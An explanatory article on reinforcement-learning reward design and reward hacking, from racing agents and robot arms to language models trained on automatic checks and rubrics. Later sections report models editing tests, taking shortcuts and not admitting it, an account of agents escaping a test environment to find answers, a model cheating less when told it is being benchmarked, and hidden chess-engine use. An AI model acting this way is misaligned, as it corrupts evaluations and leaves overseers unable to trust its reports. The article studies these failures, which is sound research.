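| Tyre slip | −(sum over the tyres of slip ratio, at most 1, times slip angle) | Keep control |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent | Overtake and defend |
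| Any collision | −1 | Avoid contact |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² | Avoid hitting cars from behind |
| Unsporting collision | −1 | Avoid collisions that are probably the agent's fault |

GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per decision, so a reward 22 seconds away counts for a tenth of its full value. A reward one lap away, about 114 seconds on one of the tracks, counts for less than a hundred-thousandth. At the start of a race, a reward for winning would have had practically no effect, which is one reason for rewarding the agent for each metre it advances.

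Rewarding progress alone taught the agent to drive fast, but it learned to follow fast opponents rather than race them, because it could keep earning progress without risking a crash. The developers therefore added the passing term, which covers opponents up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. The term is negative when an opponent gains on the agent, so the agent can't gain reward overall by repeatedly dropping back and catching up. Randløv and Alstrøm's first bicycle reward had no such penalty.

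When Wurman and colleagues removed the off-course penalty, the agent left the track more often and its lap times also got worse. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, a penalty based on squared speed would have been enormous, so they based it on plain speed and doubled it in two difficult sections. They also dropped the tyre-slip term on that track.

Collisions caused the most trouble. In real and simulated racing, human stewards decide who is to blame for a collision, using vague rules that depend on context. The agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. The team first tried to write rules that assigned blame, and penalised the agent only when it was at fault. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, every version had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without a penalty, which caused problems in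 a test race a week before its first public event in July 2021. The team then switched to a small penalty for any collision, whoever was at fault, and larger penalties for the worst kinds. On the Sarthe track, raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent timid, so the team added the term for unsporting collisions instead.

GT Sophy's driving behaviour depended on its training opponents and on human selection, as well as on its reward. With the same reward, an agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. The team saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and had a committee and test drivers pick the ones to race. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many variations of the reward and ended up using a separate policy for the first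 2,100 metres.

GT Sophy's team lost to four of the world's best players in July 2021 by 86 points to 70, and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the events, the developers changed the reward, the training, the network and the opponents, so we can't credit the improvement to any one change. Even in October, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe.

### The best reward depends on the learner

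The developers of both systems wanted their agents to win, but trained them on rewards for many other things. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave a general account of why this can be sensible. They distinguished the reward, which the agent learns from, from the fitness, which is the designer's own measure of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the resulting optimal reward problem as

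R\* ∈ argmax_R E[F(A_M(R))]

where A_M(R) is the policy that a learning procedure A produces in environment M with reward R, and F is the fitness of that policy. The best reward is the one that produces the fittest agent. For an agent that always finds the optimal policy, the fitness itself would do as the reward, provided it can be written as one. For an agent with limited time, memory or foresight, another reward may work better.

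The corridor is a small example of this. Suppose the designer judges the agent by the original reward, but the agent considers only the next reward, so it settles for the 2 whenever it starts in cell 2. If we add a reward of 3 for entering cell 3 and 4 for entering cell 4, the agent always goes right and reaches the 10. But with the same added rewards, a far-sighted agent with γ = 0.9 would move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, because from cell 4 this is worth about 35, more than the 10 it would get by going right.

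In one of Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiments, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so thirst mattered only as an obstacle to eating. The researchers tried many reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained a Q-learning agent with each one and measured its fitness over its lifetime. The reward function that led to the highest fitness penalized hunger less when the agent was not thirsty, which gave the agent immediate feedback for drinking.

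In another experiment, the agent could open boxes that contained food only during the second half of its life. The best reward encouraged it to open boxes from the beginning, even though this didn't improve its fitness at first, so it already had the skill when the food appeared. In both cases the researchers could find the best reward because they searched by computer and already had a fitness measure, whereas human designers usually search by hand.

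### Design by trial and error

For a 2023 paper, Serena Booth, Brad Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The usual procedure is to write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, and revise the reward until the behaviour looks right.

Since the best reward depends on the learner, this procedure may produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used for testing. Booth and colleagues examined this with the same hungry and thirsty agent. They ranked many reward functions by how well agents performed with them, then repeated the ranking with different algorithms and settings. The rankings showed little or no correlation (below 0.2), so a reward that was best in one setting could be poor in another.

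They then asked experts to design a reward for this task, and 68% overfitted theirs to the setting they tested it in. One participant first tried a reward that led a standard deep Q-learning algorithm to score 138,092 on average, but eventually chose one that led the same algorithm to score 1,031.

Some of the rewards were wrong for any learner: when the food and water were 15 steps apart instead of 5, even the optimal policies for 53% of the experts' rewards performed the task badly. A likely reason is that 83% of the experts chose rewards by ranking the four states from best to worst, without working out what the rewards would add up to. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The order seems reasonable, but an agent can collect 0.3 on most steps by staying at the water and never eating, so a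 long trip to the food may not be worth it.

These results come from one very simple task, and the experts had less time and less at stake than they would in a real project. Still, real projects have more terms to balance, and each trial takes much longer.

### A crash or a parked car

A designer can find some mistakes in a reward function without training an agent, by comparing the returns it gives to a few imagined outcomes. Knox and colleagues did this for published reward functions from research on self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, so the parked car should have the higher return.

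One reward from 2019 gives (v − 40)/40 at each step for driving at a speed of v between 40 and 80 km/h, and −10 for a collision. A car that drives at 60 km/h for 100 steps and then crashes has an undiscounted return of

100 · 0.5 − 10 = 40

A parked car can't earn more than 0, so this reward scores the crash higher than staying parked. The penalty cancels the reward from only 20 steps of ordinary driving, though it is large compared with the reward for any single step. Of the nine published rewards that Knox and colleagues could check in this way, seven scored the crash higher.

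A reward function can pass this test and still reward dangerous driving. Another reward, for crossing intersections, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. A crash is clearly worse than waiting, but if q is the probability of a crash, crossing is worth 1 − q − 10q before the step penalties, which is positive when q is below 1/11. An agent maximising this reward would rather cross than wait forever even if it crashed once in every 12 attempts. Knox and colleagues convert such thresholds into kilometres per collision, which designers can compare with human drivers' records.

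The learning algorithm can also alter a reward function that looks safe. Some programs clip all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so a penalty of −1,000,000 for a collision becomes −1, the same size as a reward of 1 for reaching the destination.

Designers seldom write about such problems. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of 19 driving papers used shaping rewards. Of the eight they examined in detail, none separated the shaping from the reward for the actual task or used a shaping method known to be safe. Three of the eight reported total reward, including shaping, as their measure of performance, so a higher score might have meant only that the agent collected more shaping rewards.

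Knox says that the field has no established best practices yet, but suggests that designers start by listing the few outcomes that distinguish success from failure, such as travel time and collisions. They should then combine these in a weighted sum and adjust the weights until the order of the returns matches their own preferences, including preferences between risky options. They should keep shaping rewards in a separate function. Knox also recommends rewards whose total has an obvious meaning. For example, if the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken.

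### Rewards written by language models

Writing a reward, training an agent and revising the reward is slow work for people, but a program can repeat the cycle many times. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a large language model to write the reward. The model takes the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward functions in Python. The system trains an agent with each one and keeps the reward whose agent performs the task best. It then gives the model a summary of how the value of each term in that reward changed during training and prompts it for improved versions. On most tasks in the original tests, the resulting rewards worked better than those written by human experts.

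Eureka in effect searches for an optimal reward, so it needs a measure of fitness. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out that a person still has to define this measure. In their system, the language model creates the measure from a description of the task, and they report results at least as good as Eureka's. They also found that the average reward function the model wrote failed, so the method depends on generating many and selecting well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

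A numerical measure of success can also miss how the agent achieved it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid was supposed to push a package gently to a target, but with a reward from Eureka, it threw the package there. The paper's system, RDA, divides the instruction into subtasks such as "stand behind the package". A model that can interpret images scores each subtask from videos of the trained agent and describes what went wrong, and RDA uses this description to revise the reward.

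Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tasks for a robot arm and 4 for a humanoid. On the arm tasks, RDA and Eureka both did much better than the rewards that came with the simulators. On the humanoid tasks, the two succeeded about equally often, but RDA's agents got higher ratings for how closely they followed the instructions. Those ratings came from an image-reading model made by the same company as the model that selected the rewards, so it may miss some of the same problems.

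*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a similar system, used in an attempt to match GT Sophy without its carefully tuned reward. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, the system trained agents with the five most promising, and a person commented on the best agent.

### Comparing the automatic designers

By 2026 there were many such systems, but their developers had tested them with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, presents BIRD, a benchmark that compares six of them under the same conditions: Eureka, RDA, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\* and CARD. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 agents, except CARD's, which trained four.

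REvolve did best overall. It keeps several groups of rewards and combines members of the same group, whereas Eureka develops only the current winner. It fell behind RDA on the humanoid tasks, and no other method was consistently better than the rest. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, by adding each to the methods where it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
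- summarising the feedback for the language model
- judging rewards by whether the agent completes the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Most of the others, including many of the researchers' own ideas, made little or no clear difference. RDA combined with several simple choices beat all the published methods except REvolve, and a version with access to the simulators' own rewards also beat REvolve.

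The researchers also used the EPIC distance to compare the generated rewards with the simulators' own, which they call reference rewards. The generated rewards were much closer to the reference rewards than random rewards were. Over five rounds of revision the agents improved, but the generated rewards did not get closer to the reference. Agents trained on closer rewards did not perform better either. This fits Singh, Lewis and Barto's argument that the best reward for training need not resemble the measure of success.

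Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how fully each agent completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores on simple tasks for a robot arm (rank correlation 0.78), but much less well on simulated care tasks such as feeding a patient (0.36) and on humanoid walking and crawling (0.26).

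Nine of the 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoids flailed instead of walking or crawling. The learning algorithm was not the only cause, because the researchers wrote two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned about as much. In one care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That force, about the weight of 300 kilograms, would cause a real person severe pain.

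The study's only two raters had both helped write the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Across all the tasks, they rated only 11 of 75 clips with high completion as very unnatural, so the problem was concentrated in certain tasks. But it seems hard to fix by adding an automatic judge, because on the agents with the highest benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the human raters' error.

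### Scoring the answers of language models

The designers of a racing agent can measure speed and collisions, but there is no simple formula for whether an essay is clear or a mathematical answer is correct. Developers who train language models mainly use automatic checks, learned reward models and rubrics instead.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known example of training with automatic checks. Its first version, R1-Zero, learned from the sum of two rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, or whether a program passed a set of tests. The model had to put its mathematical answers in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that they were easy to check. The format reward depended on whether the model wrote its reasoning between special markers, separate from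 the answer. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during training.

DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because its researchers had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. With only the two simple rewards, R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and often mixed languages. For the full R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, although this slightly lowered the model's accuracy. It also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no simple rule can check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

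A learned reward model usually starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and say which is better. A neural network r then learns to give each answer a score, so that

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change it. Reward models can capture qualities that people recognise but can't define. But they learn from a limited set of answers, and may be wrong about the unusual ones that training produces.

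A rubric is a list of separate criteria, often with points, that a language model uses to grade an answer. For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for a correct dose, and −4 for an invented reference. An answer that recommends urgent care but leaves out the dose and invents a reference gets 1 point out of 8. This is a weighted sum, like the table for Dota 2, except that a language model decides whether each criterion is met. Rubrics make it easier to see why an answer scored badly. But they reward only what their writers thought to include, and the grader can make mistakes.

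Since R1, developers have extended automatic checks to longer tasks and used rubrics where such checks are impossible. DeepSeek still trained V3.2, from late 2025, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and multi-step tasks, plus a length penalty. For general requests, a language model graded the responses using a separate rubric for each request. In November 2025 the company described a mathematics model that learned from another model's grades of its proofs. Checking final answers isn't enough for such work, because a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning and a proof has no final answer to check.

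In programming, the choice of reward depends on what a developer can check. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that running the code is the most faithful reward where possible. But a test result is often too coarse, so CodeRL, a system from 2022, gave −1 for a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails a test and 1 for one that passes them all. For repairs to large software projects, running the tests can take a lot of computation, and one system instead rewarded similarity to the repair that human programmers had made. This takes less computation, but it can penalise a correct repair that looks different.

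When developers combine several kinds of reward, Masud and colleagues recommend making the less reliable ones depend on the more reliable ones. In one system they describe, a learned judge scores the model's reasoning, but the score counts only if the program passes its tests. If the rewards were simply added together, a high score for reasoning could make up for code that doesn't work.

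## Why do agents score highly without doing what was intended?

OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent learned from the game's points, which are given for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

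This failure came from the points for targets. The agent can score from a target again each time it reappears, and no part of the reward depends on finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) describes these points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. The bonus for entering cell 3 also changed the best policy in the corridor, and the reward for the circling bicycle had a similar flaw. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

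Getting a high reward in a way that the designer did not intend is known as reward hacking. A robotics example comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, who trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward only for stacking, the agent learned nothing, so they added rewards for earlier stages:

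| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The second reward was supposed to detect a grasp, since the brick can't be that high unless the arm is holding it. But one version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the reward by flipping the brick over. In the usual account, that point was on the brick's underside, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

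Another of their agents held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the one for stacking. The total reward still favoured stacking. Over an episode of 150 steps, the grasping reward could total at most 37.5, while agents that stacked reliably earned more than 100. The agent never learned to get past the gap between the two rewards. Popov and colleagues found that they could avoid such problems by starting episodes at random points along successful attempts. The plain reward for stacking was then enough.

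### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

A reward that stands in for what the designer really wants is a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, suppose that the designer's real aim can also be written as a reward, the true reward. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

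where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. This proxy gives the same score to some sets of rooms that differ in value, but across the eight possible sets it never ranks a worse one above a better one.

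This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true returns are 0.5 and 1.

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite environment, if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a sum of expected visits times rewards, so each reward function has a direction in the space of possible visit counts along which the return rises fastest. If these directions differ, some small change in visit counts raises one return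 and lowers the other. An agent that takes every action with some positive probability can make a small change in any direction that the environment allows.

Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. Considering only a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, can help, because there may be no policy where the harmful step would lead. For any finite set whose policies don't all have the same visit counts, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial.

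Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only problem is some behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward that the agent would never discover. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice. But checking that a proxy leaves out only minor details does not guarantee that it is safe, and a reward for a narrow task will almost always conflict somewhere with people's broader values. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

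### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, as the agent gets better at maximising a proxy reward, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this with the geometry of visit counts in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

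In a simplified boat race, hitting a target takes one minute, a lap takes three, and the boat has four minutes. The proxy reward gives 1 point for each target and each lap, but the designer cares only about laps. The boat starts out idle, and the numbers are averages over many races.

| Stage of training | Targets | Laps | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four minutes in use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
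| Proxy at its maximum | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

At first the boat has time to spare, so it can raise the proxy fastest by increasing targets and laps equally. Once it has used all its time, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up laps, each of which frees enough time for three targets.

In general, the possible visit counts form a shape with flat sides, and training moves the agent through it roughly in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the agent reaches a side. After that, the agent can only move along the side, and the true reward falls if its new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward. Each further side changes the direction again, so the true reward may start to fall there too.

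The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step for which

(increase in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward as a vector (strictly, the part of it that can affect the ranking of policies). In the boat race, the angle is 45 degrees and the length is √2, so the threshold is 1. The first stretch of training raises the proxy by 1.41 per unit of distance and the second by only 0.63. The rule therefore stops training at one target and one lap, where the true reward is highest.

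The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ of the proxy might fall. If the designer cared only about targets, the true reward would also be 45 degrees from the proxy, and stopping at the same point would give a true reward of 1 instead of 4.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grids, random environments and trees, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The visit counts are hard to estimate in large environments, and the guarantee fails if the designer's guess for θ is too small.

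In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against learned reward models and found that performance on the intended objective rose at first, then fell as optimization continued. The effect was weaker for reward models that were larger or had more training data.

Even a small error in a reward can lead to the worst possible policy. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give an example with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. From the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before reaching the stepping stone again. If M is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that always moves on earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer instead gives the stepping stone a reward of 1, because it leads to the goal, moving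 on earns about 0.21 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Van Roy argues that the designer has confused reward with value, and warns that rewards learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake. In a 2017 experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge*, people compared short clips of play, and a program learned a reward from their choices. The trained agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. People had presumably preferred clips in which the player approached the key, and the program learned to reward the approach itself.

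### More capable agents and sudden failures

A proxy that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. The best-known experiments on this problem were done in 2022. *Reward hacking* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025) describes their data, which covers four environments with flawed rewards: traffic control, the response to COVID-19, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game *Riverraid*. The researchers varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the neural network or the length of training.

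Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe versions of three of these tasks:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Control some of the cars on a motorway to keep traffic flowing | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join |
| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules even when infections are low |
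| Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |

Blocking the road can score higher than letting everyone join, as in this invented example. If letting everyone join slows all 20 cars to 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15. If two cars wait on the slip road and the other 18 drive at 20, the average is 18, although two drivers never get anywhere.

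Pan and colleagues often found that more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. According to Skalse and colleagues, hacking occurred in five of the nine settings tested. In some cases the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain level of capability. In the traffic task, agents with small networks let cars join, while those above a certain size blocked the road. A designer who had tested only weaker agents would not have expected the drop, because the true reward had been improving until then.

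### Cheating by language models in late 2026

These early cases come from games and simulations. According to NIST, the US standards institute, developers of large language models began to encounter reward hacking when they used reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. For example, a model rewarded for passing a set of tests can write the expected answers into its program or edit the tests.

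Researchers now also look for this behaviour in finished models, where the same term covers cheating on a task's scoring even though no reward is involved. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or finding the answer in nearby files. The models took the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In the same month, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*).

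The widest recent comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results:

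| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 2022 pattern of stronger agents hacking more doesn't hold across today's models. Low rates can still matter when agents do a lot of work, since an agent with a 0.8% rate would cheat about eight times in 1,000 such tasks. Cawley (2026) covered the results for TechRadar on December 6 under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, followed by "in settings where the stakes are higher".

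Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November post that its author calls very tentative, reports average rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 in environments designed to tempt models into cheating. Gray Swan found the same rate for both models. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).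 Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap. A model that recognises tests may therefore cheat more in real work than in tests, though there is no direct evidence that this affected Gray Swan's figures.

### What counts as intended?

All of these rates assume that we know what the designer intended, but instructions are often ambiguous. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) examines a test in which a model plays one game of chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test measures "your ability to play chess", and only a win scores. OpenAI's Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and won 19 games, but didn't mention the engine in its final answers. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

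Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. In five new attempts, Astra never used the engine, and it lost every game. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was enough on its own to reduce engine use to one game in ten. This suggests that Astra did not knowingly break a rule in the original test, although its silence about the engine still counts against it. Hoang proposes that tests should make it easy to tell a plausible reading of an unclear task from a violation of a stated rule.

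In a reply to the post, Brendan Long points out that Hoang found the wording that worked by trying many versions. A user needs to know in advance that a model will do what was intended, because nobody can list every shortcut to forbid. OpenAI's boat also broke no rule of its game. The objection therefore matters more for judging whether a model is honest than whether it is safe to use.

Designers sometimes discover what they intended only when they see the result. Some of the agents in the BIRD study flailed, and few people would think to specify that a humanoid should not flail.

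### Repairing the reward

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method of this kind, preference-based reward repair. It keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction g:

R_new(s, a, s′) = R_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The program trains an agent on the current reward and collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. It then adjusts g to fit the comparisons and repeats the process. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method is designed to leave both rewards unchanged where possible. If the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method is designed to favour lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. For the boat, this would mean reducing the points for circling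 in the lagoon. This design assumes that most flawed rewards score some behaviour too highly, though the method can still work if they don't.

The experiments covered the three tasks in the table above and a small grid where an agent has to water tomatoes. On every task, the method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. The final agent also did better than the reference policy on all four tasks. However, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with people, who might overlook a hack or disagree about it. Each method also had only three training runs, and in the glucose task, performance eventually got worse as training on the repaired reward continued.

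### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to limit how far the agent moves from a policy that people already trust. The KL penalty used with language models does this by penalising the agent when its action probabilities differ from those of the starting model. If the starting model is good, this makes strange behaviour that happens to score well less likely.

Policies with similar action probabilities can get different results, since one unusual turn of the wheel can take a car off the road. Work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues from 2024 suggests that limiting changes in which states the agent visits is often better than limiting changes in action probabilities. In a comparison by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, reward repair did better than the best versions of this method. Their reference policies were mediocre, so staying close to them limited how much the results could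 improve. Reward repair uses the reference only for comparison, and it still did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference was a random network.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes how the agent interprets its reward. The agent assumes that the designer wrote a reward that works well in the training environment, and asks which true rewards would make that choice likely:

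P(R | R_w) ∝ P(R) · P(R_w | R)

P(R_w | R) ∝ exp(β · J_R(π_w))

Here R_w is the written reward, R is a possible true reward, and π_w is the policy that R_w produces in the training environment. A larger β means the agent assumes that the designer chose R_w more carefully.

Suppose a robot trains on a map with grass and paths, and later meets lava. Lava had no effect on any return during training, so whatever number the written reward gives for lava is no evidence of its true reward. The robot should remain uncertain about lava, but uncertainty alone may not keep it away. If the true reward for crossing is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and the shortcut saves time worth 2 points, crossing is worth 2 points on average. The robot avoids the lava only if it also gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the 2017 experiments in small grid worlds, agents that planned cautiously in this way mostly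 avoided lava.

The method depends on the written reward working well during training, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note isn't true of their tasks. The boat's reward failed in the game it was written for, so an agent using this method would take its own circling as evidence that the designer valued circling. A cautious agent may also avoid new things that are harmless or useful. Van Roy suggests that agents should keep learning about the reward as they act, and ask when a mistake could be serious. For example, when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether this included food. Van Roy adds that practical algorithms for doing this at scale are still needed.

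### Learning less from detected hacks

A developer who can recognise hacks during training can also stop the model from learning them. This matters beyond the task itself, because hacking may affect what a model pursues elsewhere. With GRPO, the effect depends on what happens to the answers that a detector catches. Suppose a model writes eight programs, of which two solve the problem, two pass the tests by cheating and four fail. The formula gives these advantages:

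| Treatment of the two hacks | Honest solution | Caught hack | Missed hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both missed | +1 | – | +1 |
| Both caught and scored 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| Both caught and left out | +1.41 | 0 | – |
| One caught and scored 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| One caught and left out | +1.15 | 0 | +1.15 |

If the detector catches both hacks, training works well whether the caught answers get a low score or are left out. But if it catches only one, the other gets a larger advantage than it would have without a detector, because fewer answers in the group now have a high score. Training then shifts the model towards hacks that the detector misses. Leaving out the caught answer weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

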